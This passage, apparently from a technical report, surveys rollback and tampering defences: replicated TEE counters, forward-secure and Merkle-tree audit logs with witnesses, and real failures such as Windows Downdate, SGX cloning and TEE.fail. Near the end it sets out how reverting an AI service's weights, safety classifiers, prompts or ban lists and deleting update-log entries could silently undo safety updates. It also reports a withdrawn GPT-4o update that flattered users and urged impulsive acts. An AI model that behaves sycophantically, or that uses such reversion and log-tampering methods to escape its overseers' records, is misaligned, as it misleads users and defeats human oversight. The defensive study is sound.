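where k is the number of machines that may fail in any way, r is the number of those that may be rolled back, and b is the number of healthy machines that may crash and return with their data intact. For one failure and no rollbacks, the formula gives three machines. If the failure may be a rollback and at least one healthy machine may restart, it gives four, the same as ROTE. But if healthy machines never restart, three are enough again, because the group can safely ignore the stored data of any machine that does. The extra machine is needed only because an honest restart looks like an attack.

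Fixed limits are awkward for a service that runs for years, because every machine will eventually restart. Keshavarzi and colleagues so also designed TEE-Rex, which allows any number of machines to be rolled back over time, as long as this does not happen too often. It needs d + c + 1 machines, where d is the number that may stop permanently or keep crashing forever, and c is the number that may crash at least once, including those d. If one machine may fail permanently and three may crash at least once, the group needs five. When crashes exceed the limits, TEE-Rex may stop answering but does not return old data. It does not need protected counters or persistent storage.

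Servers that vote, such as those in Chimera, need to recover their votes as well as any stored value. If a server forgets a vote, copying the latest agreed log from its neighbours does not ensure that it won't vote twice. The forgotten vote may concern a decision that the group has not yet made, and which is therefore not in the log.

### The first start and the total reset

When a group of machines first starts, no member has a record of earlier state. Attestation can show that each machine runs the right code, but not that this is the only group or that no earlier group existed. A trusted party has to confirm both points, and the same problem arises if every machine loses its memory.

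| Design | Who vouches for the first members | If an attacker resets every machine |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | An administrator | Old state can pass as current |
| LCM | An administrator, who checks the enclave and distributes keys | The enclave halts when a client with a newer record returns |
| Nimble | Clients, who check attestation and a published identity | No majority can sign, so the service stops |
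| Rollbaccine | The customer or a separate trusted service | The program detects the loss but cannot recover |

Nimble's published identity is a hash of the first endorsers' public keys. A provider could start a second, equally genuine set of endorsers, but that set would have a different hash. The protection therefore depends on every customer knowing the right hash, which Angel and colleagues assume.

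Replacing members later is easier, because the old ones can vouch for the new. In Nimble, the outgoing endorsers sign their final state and erase their keys. The new endorsers start only after checking that a majority of the old group has stopped and that a majority of the new group holds the same, latest state. With a million ledgers, the change interrupts service for about seven seconds. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) uses a group of TEEs to track how much private information a system has already released. It calls the ability to replace members critical for production systems and notes that ROTE lacks it.

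If Nimble loses a majority of its endorsers, nobody can vouch for their replacements. Angel and colleagues suggest that customers regularly save the latest entries of their ledgers somewhere safe, and agree to restart only from a copy at least that recent. A customer who has not done so can accept the provider's copy after checking the old endorsers' signatures. But older copies also have valid signatures, so a provider could carry out a rollback attack by deliberately crashing the endorsers and getting the customer to accept last month's copy.

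An enclave could try to detect rollbacks by publishing a hash of each new state to a public blockchain and looking up the latest one after a restart. Many independent parties keep copies of the blockchain, and nobody can reset them all. But the enclave reaches it through its host, which can show it a copy made up of genuine blocks that ends before the latest entry. To check that the copy is recent, the enclave could publish a random number after each restart and wait for it to appear in the chain, though two clones of the enclave could both pass this test. *The Forking Way*, a study of systems that combine TEEs with blockchains, found that these systems often connect the two incorrectly.

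### Who controls the machines

A group of machines adds protection only if one attacker cannot control them all. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their limit on failures is realistic only if machines fail independently, and that a malicious cloud provider could attack every machine at once. Rollbaccine would still not run on old data, but the customer's data would be lost. Chu and colleagues argue that providers have a reason not to launch such an attack, because the customer would notice and could take action.

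Machines in separate places can still share an operator or a hardware flaw. Angel and colleagues ran their three endorsers in separate Azure data centres, which protects against a fire or power failure in one of them, but the same company operated all three. If the endorsers all use the same kind of TEE, a flaw that exposes one endorser's signing key may expose the others' too. Signal's key recovery service addresses both problems. According to *TeeDAO*, it spreads each user's key material across three kinds of TEE in different companies' clouds.

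The same condition would apply to an AI developer that stored the version numbers of its model checkpoints on several of its own machines. An intruder who took over one machine could not revert them unnoticed. But anyone with administrator rights over the whole group could reset every machine and then decide what counts as the first start.

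## When does a hash-chained log reveal deleted or altered entries?

Counters and groups of machines protect a program's latest state. An audit log has to protect its past as well, because an investigator may need an entry from months ago. The usual tool is a hash chain like Memoir's, in which each entry's hash covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here H is a public hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose a server writes five entries and stores each hash beside its entry:

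1. 09:00 Service started
2. 09:12 Alice logged in
3. 09:20 Mallory logged in
4. 09:25 Mallory copied the customer list
5. 09:31 Mallory logged out

An auditor checks the file by recomputing every hash from the start. Whether the check fails depends on how Mallory tampers with the file.

| What Mallory does | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Changes the name in entry 3 to Alice | Hashing h₂ with the new entry does not give the stored h₃ |
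| Deletes entry 3 | Hashing h₂ with entry 4 does not give the stored h₄ |
| Deletes entries 4 and 5 | h₁, h₂ and h₃ are all correct |

The shortened log passes because it is exactly the file that the server held at 09:20. Cutting entries off the end of a log, called truncation, is therefore a rollback attack. Mallory does not need a saved copy of the old log, because the current file contains every earlier version.

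Mallory can hide the other two changes with a little more work. The hash function uses no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can change entry 3 and recompute h₃, h₄ and h₅ to make the chain consistent again.

To detect this, the auditor needs a copy of h₅ from somewhere Mallory can't reach. No log with changed or missing entries will produce the same h₅. A colleague who had noted only h₃ could detect the changed name but not the truncation, because a hash held elsewhere protects only the entries up to that point. The latest hash is called the log's head. If the operator signs it, anyone holding this signed log head can prove to others that it came from the operator.

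### Keys that the machine erases

A machine that is often offline cannot send out a head after every entry. It could instead tag each entry with a message authentication code (MAC), which only someone with a secret key can compute. But an intruder who takes over the machine also gets the key, and can then recompute the MACs along with the hashes.

Forward security limits the damage by replacing the key after each use. Bellare and Yee (2001) applied it to access logs on machines that an intruder may break into. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, had described a full design, in which the machine and a trusted server start with a shared key A₁. For entry i, the machine does the following:

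1. It computes the chain's next hash, hᵢ.
2. It computes a tag for hᵢ with the key Aᵢ.
3. It hashes Aᵢ to get the next key, Aᵢ₊₁, and erases Aᵢ.

If an attacker takes over the machine after entry 5, the only key they find there is A₆. Forging entry 3 would require A₃, which they can't feasibly compute from A₆ because that would mean reversing the hash function. The trusted server still has A₁, so it can compute all the later keys and check every tag.

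Schneier and Kelsey note that, even with this approach, an intruder decides what the machine writes after the break-in. They add that cryptography cannot prevent anyone from deleting entries; that takes a medium nobody can erase, such as a paper printout. They suggest matching how often the machine uploads its log to how often its owner expects break-ins.

Schneier and Kelsey's design was still open to truncation. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), Ma and Tsudik pointed out that if Mallory deletes entries 4 and 5, the first three tags remain valid and the server has no record of how many entries there should be. Schneier and Kelsey had expected the server to detect a deletion at its next contact with the machine. It would do so if the log had to continue or close properly, because Mallory lacks A₄, the key for the next entry. But if the machine writes nothing more, the log looks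 as if nothing has happened there since 09:20.

Ma and Tsudik also found a way to deceive an auditor who reads the log before the server has received it. The auditor checks the hash chain and asks the server to verify only the last tag, since that tag covers all the earlier entries. Mallory can change entry 3, recompute the chain and write an entry 6 with a valid tag under A₆. The tags on entries 3 to 5 are now wrong, but nobody discovers this until the server gets the full log and checks every tag.

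Their remedy for truncation replaces the separate tags with one running tag:

tᵢ = H(tᵢ₋₁ ‖ MAC(Aᵢ, entryᵢ))

The machine keeps only the latest value and erases the others. To pass off a log of three entries as complete, Mallory would need t₃, but the machine has overwritten it and Mallory can't recompute it without the erased keys. The machine also registers each new log with the server, so an intruder can't delete the whole log and claim it never existed. But checking one entry requires processing all of them, and a single damaged entry makes the tag check fail without showing which entry is damaged.

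Ma and Tsudik also tested three versions with public-key signatures, which let anyone check the log without a secret. These took 5.6 to 30 milliseconds per entry on a laptop. In *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, Hartung (2017) later broke the two faster versions and another scheme, LogFAS, and found errors in the published security proofs of all three.

The running tag works only if the old tags and keys have been erased. This is a reasonable assumption about an intruder who arrives after entry 5, but not about a cloud operator who could copy the whole machine after entry 3. That copy contains the first three entries, along with t₃ and A₄. By restoring it, the operator gets a valid short log and can have the machine write different entries 4 and 5. No source here reports such an attack, but it follows from the design. Protecting a forward-secure log against the machine's own operator therefore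 still requires a counter or an outside record to establish that the log is current.

Crashes make tampering harder to recognize, because an accidental crash can also destroy the last few entries. In a crash attack, an intruder deletes entries and then crashes the machine so that the loss looks accidental. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) credits Blass and Noubir with introducing this attack and showing that all existing secure logs were vulnerable to it. SLiC, a system built to resist the attack, encrypts the entries and shuffles their order so that an intruder can't easily tell which ones to delete.

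### Eleven years of truncation in Linux

Truncation also affected journald, a logging program that almost all modern Linux distributions install. Journald has offered forward-secure sealing since 2012. An administrator who turns it on stores a verification key on another machine, and journald seals the log with a new key every 15 minutes by default. In *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, Dörre and Ottenhues found three ways to tamper with a sealed log without the verification tool detecting it.

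The most serious flaw was that the tool accepted entries too old for their key, although it rejected entries that were too new. An intruder who broke in at 10:05 could therefore invent entries dated 08:00 and seal them with the 10:00 key, which defeats the purpose of changing keys.

The truncation flaw arose because journald changed its key but wrote no seal if 15 minutes passed without an entry. An intruder could delete the last few sealed periods and resume logging, and the gap looked like a time when nothing had been logged. The third flaw let an intruder hide entries from an administrator searching for a particular service, because the tool did not fully check the index those searches use.

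Dörre and Ottenhues reported the flaws in January 2023, and the developers merged fixes for the first two that autumn. The tool now also rejects entries that are too old for their key, and journald must account for every period, including empty ones. If journald stopped during the last full period before the break-in, perhaps because the machine rebooted, an intruder can still delete, undetected, what it logged between that stop and the end of the period. Entries from the unfinished period have no protection, since the intruder finds their key on the machine.

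### Checking a long log without reading all of it

An auditor who holds an old head has to compare it with the current log, which in a hash chain means processing every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach estimated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that proving that one random event is present in a chain of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data, compared with three kilobytes in their own design.

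Some logs use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash, the head, remains. *Verifiable data structures*, from Transparency.dev, a community that develops open-source tools for such logs, gives an example with four records, whose hashes are a, b, c and d. The next level up has two hashes, ab = H(a ‖ b) and cd = H(c ‖ d), and the head is H(ab ‖ cd).

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log with a given head. To prove that entry 3 is there, the operator supplies d and ab. The auditor then takes these steps:

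1. Hash entry 3 to get c.
2. Hash c with d to get cd.
3. Hash ab with cd and compare the result with the head.

A log with four entries needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries therefore needs 20, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log begins with all the entries of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log grows from four entries to eight. The old head is the hash of the new tree's left half, so the new head is the hash of the old head and the right half's hash. The operator supplies the right half's hash, and the auditor, who already has both heads, computes one hash to check that the result matches the new head. If the operator had altered or removed any of the first four entries, no value for the right half's hash would produce a match. For other sizes the proof needs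 more hashes, but the number grows slowly with the length of the log.

A consistency proof detects truncation if someone kept an earlier head and asks for the proof. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log nobody audits is not tamper-evident, however good its data structure. In their design, whoever submits an entry must immediately pass the resulting head to auditors, or they could later collude with the operator to remove the entry.

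The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. The companies that issue certificates sometimes issue one to the wrong party, and the site's real owner may never see it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, explains that public logs let anyone notice a suspect certificate and audit the logs themselves. When a log's operator accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. According to a July 2021 draft of the same standard, from the internet standards body IETF, anyone who has seen this timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and failure to provide one is evidence that the log is not operating correctly.

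### Split views and witnesses

The proofs relate entries to a head, but do not establish that everyone has the same head. An operator could give a victim's browser a version of the log that contains a fraudulent certificate for a bank's website, and give the bank a version without it. Each could get valid inclusion and consistency proofs for its own version, and the bank would never see the certificate. This forking attack on a log is called a split view.

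The two parties could discover the deception by comparing heads. Two different heads for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, prove misconduct. If the numbers differ, the parties can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator cannot produce. But a browser and a bank ordinarily have no reason to exchange heads. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors share heads with each other or that the operator publish them where everybody sees the same ones. The logging design for smart devices in *Accountability of Things* (2023) needs only one honest auditor, but that auditor must see every receipt.

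A witness does this comparison routinely. It is an independent party that remembers the latest head it has seen from each log and signs only heads that extend it:

1. The operator sends the witness a new head, with a consistency proof from the last head that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof and stores the new head in place of the old one.
3. The witness signs the new head, and the operator attaches this signature when giving the head to users.

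A browser that accepts only heads with enough witness signatures no longer has to compare its head with the bank's. An honest witness that has signed the version of the log shown to the bank will not sign the one shown to the victim, because no consistency proof connects them. As with ROTE's four machines, users who require signatures from three of four witnesses are safe even if one witness is dishonest.

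Schneier and Kelsey had proposed something similar in 1998. In their scheme, logging machines regularly send each other their latest hashes, and each machine writes what it receives into its own log. An intruder who wants to rewrite one machine's past entries undetected then also has to tamper with the records on all the others.

Witnesses can be rolled back too. An attacker who restores a witness from an old backup can get it to sign a second history. An operator can also hide today's entries by showing a user yesterday's signed head, unless the user requires a recent date inside the witness's signature or, as in Nimble, a fresh response to a random number the user sends.

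By 2026, witnessing had shared standards and working software, but the public services described here were still mostly for trials. In a post on its 2025 plans, Transparency.dev listed a common specification for how logs request signatures from witnesses. Its *Can I get a witness network* describes ArmoredWitness, a small device with open-source hardware and software that custodians around the world can plug in and run.

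IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists two witnesses, one for testing and one for staging, the last stage before production. The company limits the testing witness to ten requests a second and promises to support it until December 2029. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that users have "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that the witness's uptime monitoring does not page anyone. Developers can use these services to try out witnessing, but an outage could leave a log without the signatures its users require.

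### How often to send out a head

Sending a head to an outside record is called anchoring, and the time between anchors determines how much an attacker can remove undetected. Suppose a server anchors its log every hour. After it sends out a head at 10:00, Mallory breaks in at 10:50 and deletes every entry made since then. At 11:00 the server sends out a head for the shortened log. This head is consistent with the one from 10:00, so auditors and witnesses have no reason to object. If Mallory had waited until just before 11:00, the attack could have removed almost an hour of entries unnoticed.

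Shorter intervals cost more. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, a logging system for AI agents, anchored 100,000 events to a public blockchain in batches of 100 for $2.30. That is 1,000 anchors at about a quarter of a cent each. At that price, a server that writes ten entries a second would face roughly these choices:

| Interval | Entries that can vanish | Anchors per year | Cost per year |
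|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 36,000 | 8,760 | $20 |
| One minute | 600 | 525,600 | $1,200 |
| One second | 10 | 31.5 million | $73,000 |

Blockchain fees change, and other records may be cheaper or slower. Witnesses also have limited capacity. Valsorda built an encryption-key lookup server on top of a witnessed log and set a one-second interval between heads to avoid contacting the witnesses too often.

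An operator can also anchor the log after a fixed number of entries. This limits how many entries can be lost, but when activity is low, the last few might stay unanchored for hours. A fixed schedule also makes a missing head a warning sign, as long as the server sends one even when it has logged nothing new. Without a schedule, an intruder could block the anchors and lengthen the exposed period without anyone noticing.

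With a running tag and forward-secure keys, which change after every entry, Mallory could not remove what the server logged between 10:00 and 10:50 without detection. The server's operator still could, by restoring a copy from 10:00.

The choice of record depends on who might want to rewrite the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. They consider a transparency log or time-stamping service suitable for parties who have agreed on one in advance, and recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties who have not. Brömme points out in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) that an append-only log the operator runs within its own systems still requires trust in the operator.

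An attacker could carry out some actions and erase their log entries before the next anchor, however short the interval. For these actions, the program can wait to proceed until the outside record has confirmed the entry, just as the PIN checker saves its count before comparing the guess. Brömme suggests anchoring high-impact events, such as human approvals and privilege changes, immediately or individually, and anchoring routine messages in periodic batches.

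## How has rollback protection failed in practice?

Most of the defences described so far are research prototypes. In products already in use, rollback protection has often failed because the maker never raised the version number or left the check switched off, rather than because of a flaw in the design.

### Old programs on fully updated phones

An Android phone runs its most sensitive code in a TEE, in small programs called trusted applications. They check PINs and fingerprints, manage encryption keys and play copy-protected films. Their files are kept in ordinary storage, and the TEE checks the maker's signature before loading them. An old version with a known security hole still passes that check, so the maker has to block it by raising a version number in the new version's signed header. The TEE's loader stores the highest number it has accepted for each program and refuses anything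 lower.

In *Spill the TeA* (USENIX Security 2024), Busch, Mao and Payer examined how often makers did this. They collected 1,330 firmware images (copies of a phone's system software) for 51 models from five vendors that held over 65 percent of the Android market. The images contained 35,541 copies of trusted applications. They then searched conference talks, security blogs and vendors' bulletins for published vulnerabilities, and matched 37 to programs in the collection.

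| Vendor | Models examined | Version numbers raised | Models that would still load a program with a known hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 22 | 190 | 16 |
| Xiaomi | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Oppo | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Vivo | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Transsion | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Only 22 of Samsung's 190 increases blocked a program with one of the 37 vulnerabilities. Transsion has a zero in the last column because the researchers found no published vulnerability in the programs on its phones, not because the phones are protected. They use a TEE called BeanPod, whose program format has no field for a version number. Some Oppo and Vivo phones use a TEE that supports version numbers, but neither vendor ever raised one.

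Busch and colleagues tested whether old programs would load on four phones with the newest firmware they could get. They gave themselves full control of Android, as an intruder might have. A Samsung S10 loaded seven vulnerable programs, and the researchers could crash six. It refused an old version of another program whose version number Samsung had raised, so rollback protection worked where Samsung had used it. A Xiaomi Redmi 9A loaded nine vulnerable programs, and seven crashed. On each of these two phones, the researchers also took control of one old program inside the TEE. They copied the one they used on the Redmi from another phone's firmware, and it had never shipped with that model.

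Removing a program from new firmware does not help either, because an attacker can bring back the file from an earlier release. The loader rejects that file only if the phone has stored a higher version number for the program.

Raising the rollback version number on one model can put others at risk. Samsung raised it for a copy-protection program on the A10 phone after fixing a critical vulnerability, but not on the S10, A40 or S20, which use the same code. Anyone comparing firmware could guess that the old version had a serious vulnerability and try it on the other models. Busch and colleagues recommend that vendors raise the number on every affected product before they publish the vulnerability. When Samsung did block a program with a known vulnerability, it did so an average of 99 days after the vulnerability was published. By the time of the S21 and S22, Samsung was raising the numbers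 routinely.

Samsung told the researchers that models released after the S22 have rollback prevention. It said it could not add this to the older phones they had reported because doing so required a huge update to its internal infrastructure. On the Pixel 6 and later phones, Google builds trusted applications into the signed firmware image instead of loading them separately.

The firmware in the study dates from 2023 and earlier, so phones on sale today may be better protected. For most models, the researchers inferred from file headers which programs would load. They could count only published vulnerabilities, and any unpublished ones would make the true exposure larger.

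### Downgrading Windows

PCs have had the same problem with old signed software. Secure Boot lets only trusted, signed programs run while a PC starts. In 2023, malware called BlackLotus got around it by installing an old version of the boot manager, the program that starts Windows. Microsoft had already released a fix for the security flaw in that version, but even fully updated Windows 11 PCs still accepted the old version's signature.

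Microsoft responded by storing a version number in the PC's firmware. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) explains that a new boot manager compares its own number with the stored one and does not run if its own is lower. Older boot managers lack this check, so the PC also has to stop trusting the 2011 certificate used to sign them. Windows updates have included both measures since July 2024, but neither is on by default. As of August 2026, Microsoft had not announced when it would revoke the certificate automatically.

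The delay has practical reasons. Some PCs' firmware cannot apply the change. Once a PC rejects the certificate, old recovery drives stop working on it and reformatting the disk does not undo the change, so the check also blocks owners who need to go back to an older version.

In 2024, Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, looked for the same weakness in the rest of Windows. SafeBreach's *Windows Downdate* (2024) describes how an attacker with administrator rights could make Windows Update install old versions of core components. Windows then reported that it was fully up to date, and its repair tools found nothing wrong. The update process checked signatures on incoming files, but a later step relied on less protected data, which an attacker could change to bypass those checks. Leviev also found no defence against downgrades in virtualization-based security, the part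 of Windows that protects passwords and keys even from an attacker who controls the rest of the system.

Leviev reported the problem in February 2024, and Microsoft released an optional fix that August. Microsoft completed its fixes in July 2025, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-21302* (2024), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. SecurityWeek quoted Microsoft's explanation that blocking so many old files required rigorous testing.

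The repair relies on a signed policy that specifies which old files Windows must refuse. An attacker who can restore old files could also restore an old policy that permits them. Some newer versions of Windows therefore tie the encryption keys for protected data to the policy version (Microsoft, *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates*, 2024). If someone rolls back both the files and the policy, Windows cannot decrypt the data.

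Microsoft lets users go back one version without losing access, because they sometimes need to uninstall a faulty update. As with a PIN checker that accepts a file one version behind its counter, an attacker with administrator rights can presumably go back one version too. Administrators can prevent this by locking the policy into the firmware, but then a PC may not start after someone uninstalls an update.

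### Why a counter does not stop clones

A program can raise its counter at every save and still be open to cloning, because it may compare its state with the counter only when it starts. Suppose a database in an enclave has saved file 8, which gives Bob access to customer records:

1. The attacker starts two copies of the enclave from file 8. The counter is at 8, so both copies accept the file.
2. Alice, connected to the first copy, removes Bob's access. That copy raises the counter to 9 and saves file 9.
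3. The attacker connects Bob to the second copy, which still has the old permissions in memory and lets Bob in.

The attacker has not restored an old file, so no comparison fails. If the second copy then saves its own state, it raises the counter to 10, and a file without Alice's change becomes the latest version.

Briongos and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in 72 published SGX applications, in a survey published in 2023 and extended in 2026. An attacker could fork 14 of the applications by cloning. Three of these, NeXUS, ShieldStore and BI-SGX, used counters that did protect them from rollback. Seven others saved no state, which made them immune to rollback but not to cloning. Databases did worst, as nine of the 14 databases surveyed were vulnerable.

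Two of the vulnerable applications were privacy services, which mix many users' requests so that nobody can link a request to a person. An operator can defeat this by starting a separate copy of the service for each user, so that no user's requests are mixed with anyone else's.

Jangid and colleagues showed in their Tamarin study that an attacker could swap the stored records of BI-SGX, a program that runs calculations on private data. They proposed giving each record a number from a monotonic counter and sealing the number with the data. Briongos and colleagues found that an attacker could defeat this fix too by running clones of the program, because it raises the counter and reads it in two separate steps. Suppose the counter is at 5. One copy raises it to 6, and the attacker pauses that copy while another raises it to 7. Both copies then read 7, and each seals a different record under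 that number. The attacker can answer a later request for record 7 with either one. If the counter returned the new value in the same operation that raised it, the copies would get 6 and 7.

Briongos and colleagues took the applications in their survey from two public lists and judged most of them by their documentation, so the survey measures designs more than products. They excluded 55 of 148 projects because the documentation was inadequate. The result of roughly 20 percent shows that designers who had thought about rollback could still overlook clones, but for these reasons it is not an estimate for commercial software.

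Eleven of the 72 applications rely on a trusted outside party, usually a blockchain, to prevent forking. One application, Proof of Luck, instead reserves every counter on the machine when it starts. This stops clones from obtaining a counter, but it also stops all other programs from doing so.

Briongos and colleagues built CloneBuster to detect clones without outside help. It uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all programs on the machine share. Each enclave fills a part of the cache chosen according to its code, then repeatedly times how long it takes to read the data back. Two copies of the same enclave choose the same part and push out each other's data, so their reads slow down. Other programs also use the cache, so CloneBuster has to distinguish a clone's pattern from ordinary interference. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed clones and false alarms and has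 a maximum of 1, reached 0.99 even when another program was using the cache heavily. CloneBuster adds about 800 lines to the code that users have to trust.

### Why servers gave up fresh memory

ROTE, Nimble and several other defences depend on enclave memory that nobody can change while the enclave runs. The first generation of SGX protected this memory even against someone who tampered with the memory chips. It kept counters for blocks of memory in a tree, with the top level stored inside the processor. If an attacker restored a block's old contents, the counters no longer matched.

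The tree did not suit large servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that each additional level let the tree protect eight times as much memory but took up space and required more memory reads. *SecScale* (2024) reports that enclaves were difficult to scale beyond 256 megabytes. Cloud customers wanted to run whole applications in enclaves, so Intel removed the tree from the server version of SGX and kept encryption and the access rules that block other software. Server SGX can now protect up to a terabyte.

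Other vendors made similar choices, as a comparison by De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025), in *BadRAM*, shows:

| TEE | Hides memory contents | Detects altered contents | Detects old contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server SGX | Yes | No | No |
| Intel TDX | Yes | Yes | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | No | No |
| Arm CCA | Yes | No | No |

TDX can store a check value with each block of memory. If an attacker restores an old block together with its old check value, the block passes the check, just as an old signed file passes a signature check.

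### Putting old memory contents back

BadRAM exploits the way a memory module reports its own size when the computer starts. An attacker with one-time access to the module can make it report a false size, using equipment that costs about $10. Two addresses then lead to the same place in memory. The TEE guards one of them, but the attacker can use the other to copy encrypted contents and put them back later. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to break SEV-SNP's attestation, so a customer could no longer rely on it to verify which code was running.

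Intel and AMD now check for such double addresses at startup. Battering RAM, a later attack by some of the same researchers, gets past that check with a small circuit board between the processor and the memory that redirects addresses only after startup. The board costs under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, and SecurityWeek reports that the attack can break both SGX and SEV-SNP. Johnson and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this gap, writing that no hardware Intel could add would detect two protected addresses leading to the same place while the system is running.

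An operator with physical access to every machine in a group such as Nimble's could presumably use this technique to restore earlier version numbers in the machines' memory.

### Stealing the keys

In the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks, a device on the memory connection records encrypted data as it passes, and the attacker works out secret keys from the recordings. Neither attack restores old data. Server TEEs encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time, so an attacker who knows how certain values look when encrypted can recognise them later. WireTap did this with the older DDR4 memory, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended it to DDR5, the kind in current servers.

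Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated the cost at about $170,000. The attack also requires control of the operating system, which they modified to place the data they wanted on the memory module they were watching. From an Intel machine that passed attestation as fully up to date, they extracted a key used to certify other attestation keys. They could then sign reports that a genuine, protected enclave was running when none was. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, which matters for AI models served from TEEs.

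A stolen attestation key undermines rollback defences that use attestation to decide which machines to trust, although the theft is not itself a rollback attack. An attacker who could forge the attestation report might obtain a CVM-Store machine's storage keys and access to its counter without running the protected code. In Nimble, a provider could present a customer who relies on attestation with a new group of false endorsers that would sign any outdated entry. Neither attack has been demonstrated, but both follow from how the systems admit machines. A stolen attestation key would not affect a log witness that uses an ordinary signing key on independent premises.

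Intel and AMD both reject responsibility for attacks of this kind. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that its protection does not cover physical attacks with such devices, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD states that it plans no fix. Intel has indicated that a microcode update, the usual way to repair a processor already in use, cannot change how its existing processors encrypt memory, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

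The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company to guard its buildings and staff but fears intruders who break in through software. It is not reasonable when the suspect is the machine's owner. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine at home, provided it passes attestation. Some of these networks have begun checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only particular processors known to be in one. The same problem would arise if an AI developer used TEEs in its own data centre to prove something to an outside auditor, because the developer would control both the building and the operating system.

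## What could be reverted in a deployed AI system, and by whom?

A developer who wants to protect an AI service against rollback first needs a list of the stored data that determines how the service behaves. The model's weights are the largest item, but a chatbot's answer to a risky question also depends on written instructions, filters around the model, and rules that decide which model receives the question. Anyone who can restore old files could revert one of these and leave the others current.

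### What an older copy would undo

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 security studies, divides an AI service into five layers. The service provider runs the first three, which are the models, the software that executes them, and the interface that receives requests and charges for them. A business that builds an application on top runs the fourth, which combines the business's instructions with the user's message, retrieved documents and the results of software tools. The fifth consists of the resulting answers and actions. At least two organisations may therefore hold files that affect a single answer.

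The table lists the main items. The teams are typical examples, and the sizes are rough estimates that assume two bytes per model parameter (a number that training adjusts) and 32 bytes, the length of a common hash, per list entry.

| Stored state | Who writes it | Rough size | What an older copy would undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Training teams | 16 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters, 2 terabytes for a trillion | All training since that copy, including safety training |
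| Safety classifiers | Safety teams | Megabytes to tens of gigabytes | Detection of recently discovered misuse |
| System prompts | Product teams, and businesses that build on the model | Kilobytes | Corrected or added instructions |
| Routing rules | Engineering teams | Kilobytes | The withdrawal of an old model, or the transfer of sensitive requests to a safer one |
| Blocked accounts and revoked keys | Security teams, partly through automatic systems | 32 megabytes per million entries | Bans, and the cancellation of stolen keys |
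| Records of updates and evaluations | Release and testing teams | Kilobytes per entry, more with full test transcripts | Evidence of what changed and how the model did in tests |

A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. Zhou and colleagues also count adapters among a provider's assets. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for one customer, so reverting to an old one would affect only that customer.

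Suppose a developer learns in March that its chatbot has been helping people write fraudulent bank emails. It makes a safety update, which is a change to weights, filters, instructions or routing meant to reduce harmful behaviour. It retrains the model to refuse, trains the classifier to recognise such requests, adds a sentence to the system prompt, and bans 200 accounts. If somebody then restores February's weights, the current classifier may still block most of the emails. If somebody restores only February's list of banned accounts, the 200 fraudsters can log in again, but the model will still refuse to help them. Overlapping protections limit the damage from a partial reversion, but they also make it harder to notice because the service behaves much as it did before the reversion.

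Restoring an old copy of the records doesn't change the system's answers, so it is useful to an attacker only in combination with another change. If someone restores February's weights and also removes the March entry from the update log, the remaining files are all authentic and consistent with each other, as if the company had never made the March update.

The age at which a copy becomes harmful also varies. Weights may stay the same for weeks, so yesterday's copy is usually still current. A list of revoked keys can change every few minutes, so restoring an hour-old copy may readmit a stolen key that has since been revoked.

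Restoring each file separately can also produce a combination that nobody has tested. The framework in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* handles this for ordinary software by treating a release as a bundle of program images, configuration files and other parts. An AI developer could bundle weights, classifiers and prompts the same way. An agent checkpoint, the saved working state of a running AI agent, would not fit easily in the bundle because each agent has its own checkpoint.

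### A withdrawn update and a returned prompt

Two events in 2025 show what reversion looks like in a large AI service. Neither was an attack.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew a GPT-4o update from ChatGPT. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's notice of the reversion, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

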